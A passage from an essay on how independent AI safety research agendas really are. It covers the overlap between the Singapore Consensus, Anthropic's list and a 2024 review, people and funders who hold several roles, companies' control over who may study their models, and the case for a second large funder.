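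AI safety's agendas are less independent than they look. The Singapore Consensus draws on Anthropic's list and on a 2024 review by Usman Anwar and colleagues, which was also the main basis for the survey's list of areas. If all three documents recommend the same thing, a reader has heard fewer than three independent opinions.

A few people and organisations also appear in several roles. The 2026 Consensus's new entry on open-weight models cites papers led by Stephen Casper six times, more than anyone else's, and he was one of its three lead writers. This may be because he did much of the relevant work, as the inventors of brain-research tools had when they recommended those tools. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that funds some AI safety research, had people on the steering committee and among the writing coordinators. O'Brien and colleagues describe the funding of four promising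 areas in some detail, and Open Philanthropy was involved in all four.

The big AI companies have a different kind of influence, because they decide who may study their most capable models. Both Singapore editions call for secure ways to give outside testers more access, and the second also calls for outside authorities to know more about how companies use AI internally. Even if outsiders rank those problems first, they may be unable to work on them without a company's permission.

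More lists would add little variety, since the same reviewers and funders could shape them all. A second large funder with different priorities would add more. It could start with the areas where the survey's respondents disagreed most, because those are where existing funders are most likely either to have missed something or to have been right to stay away.
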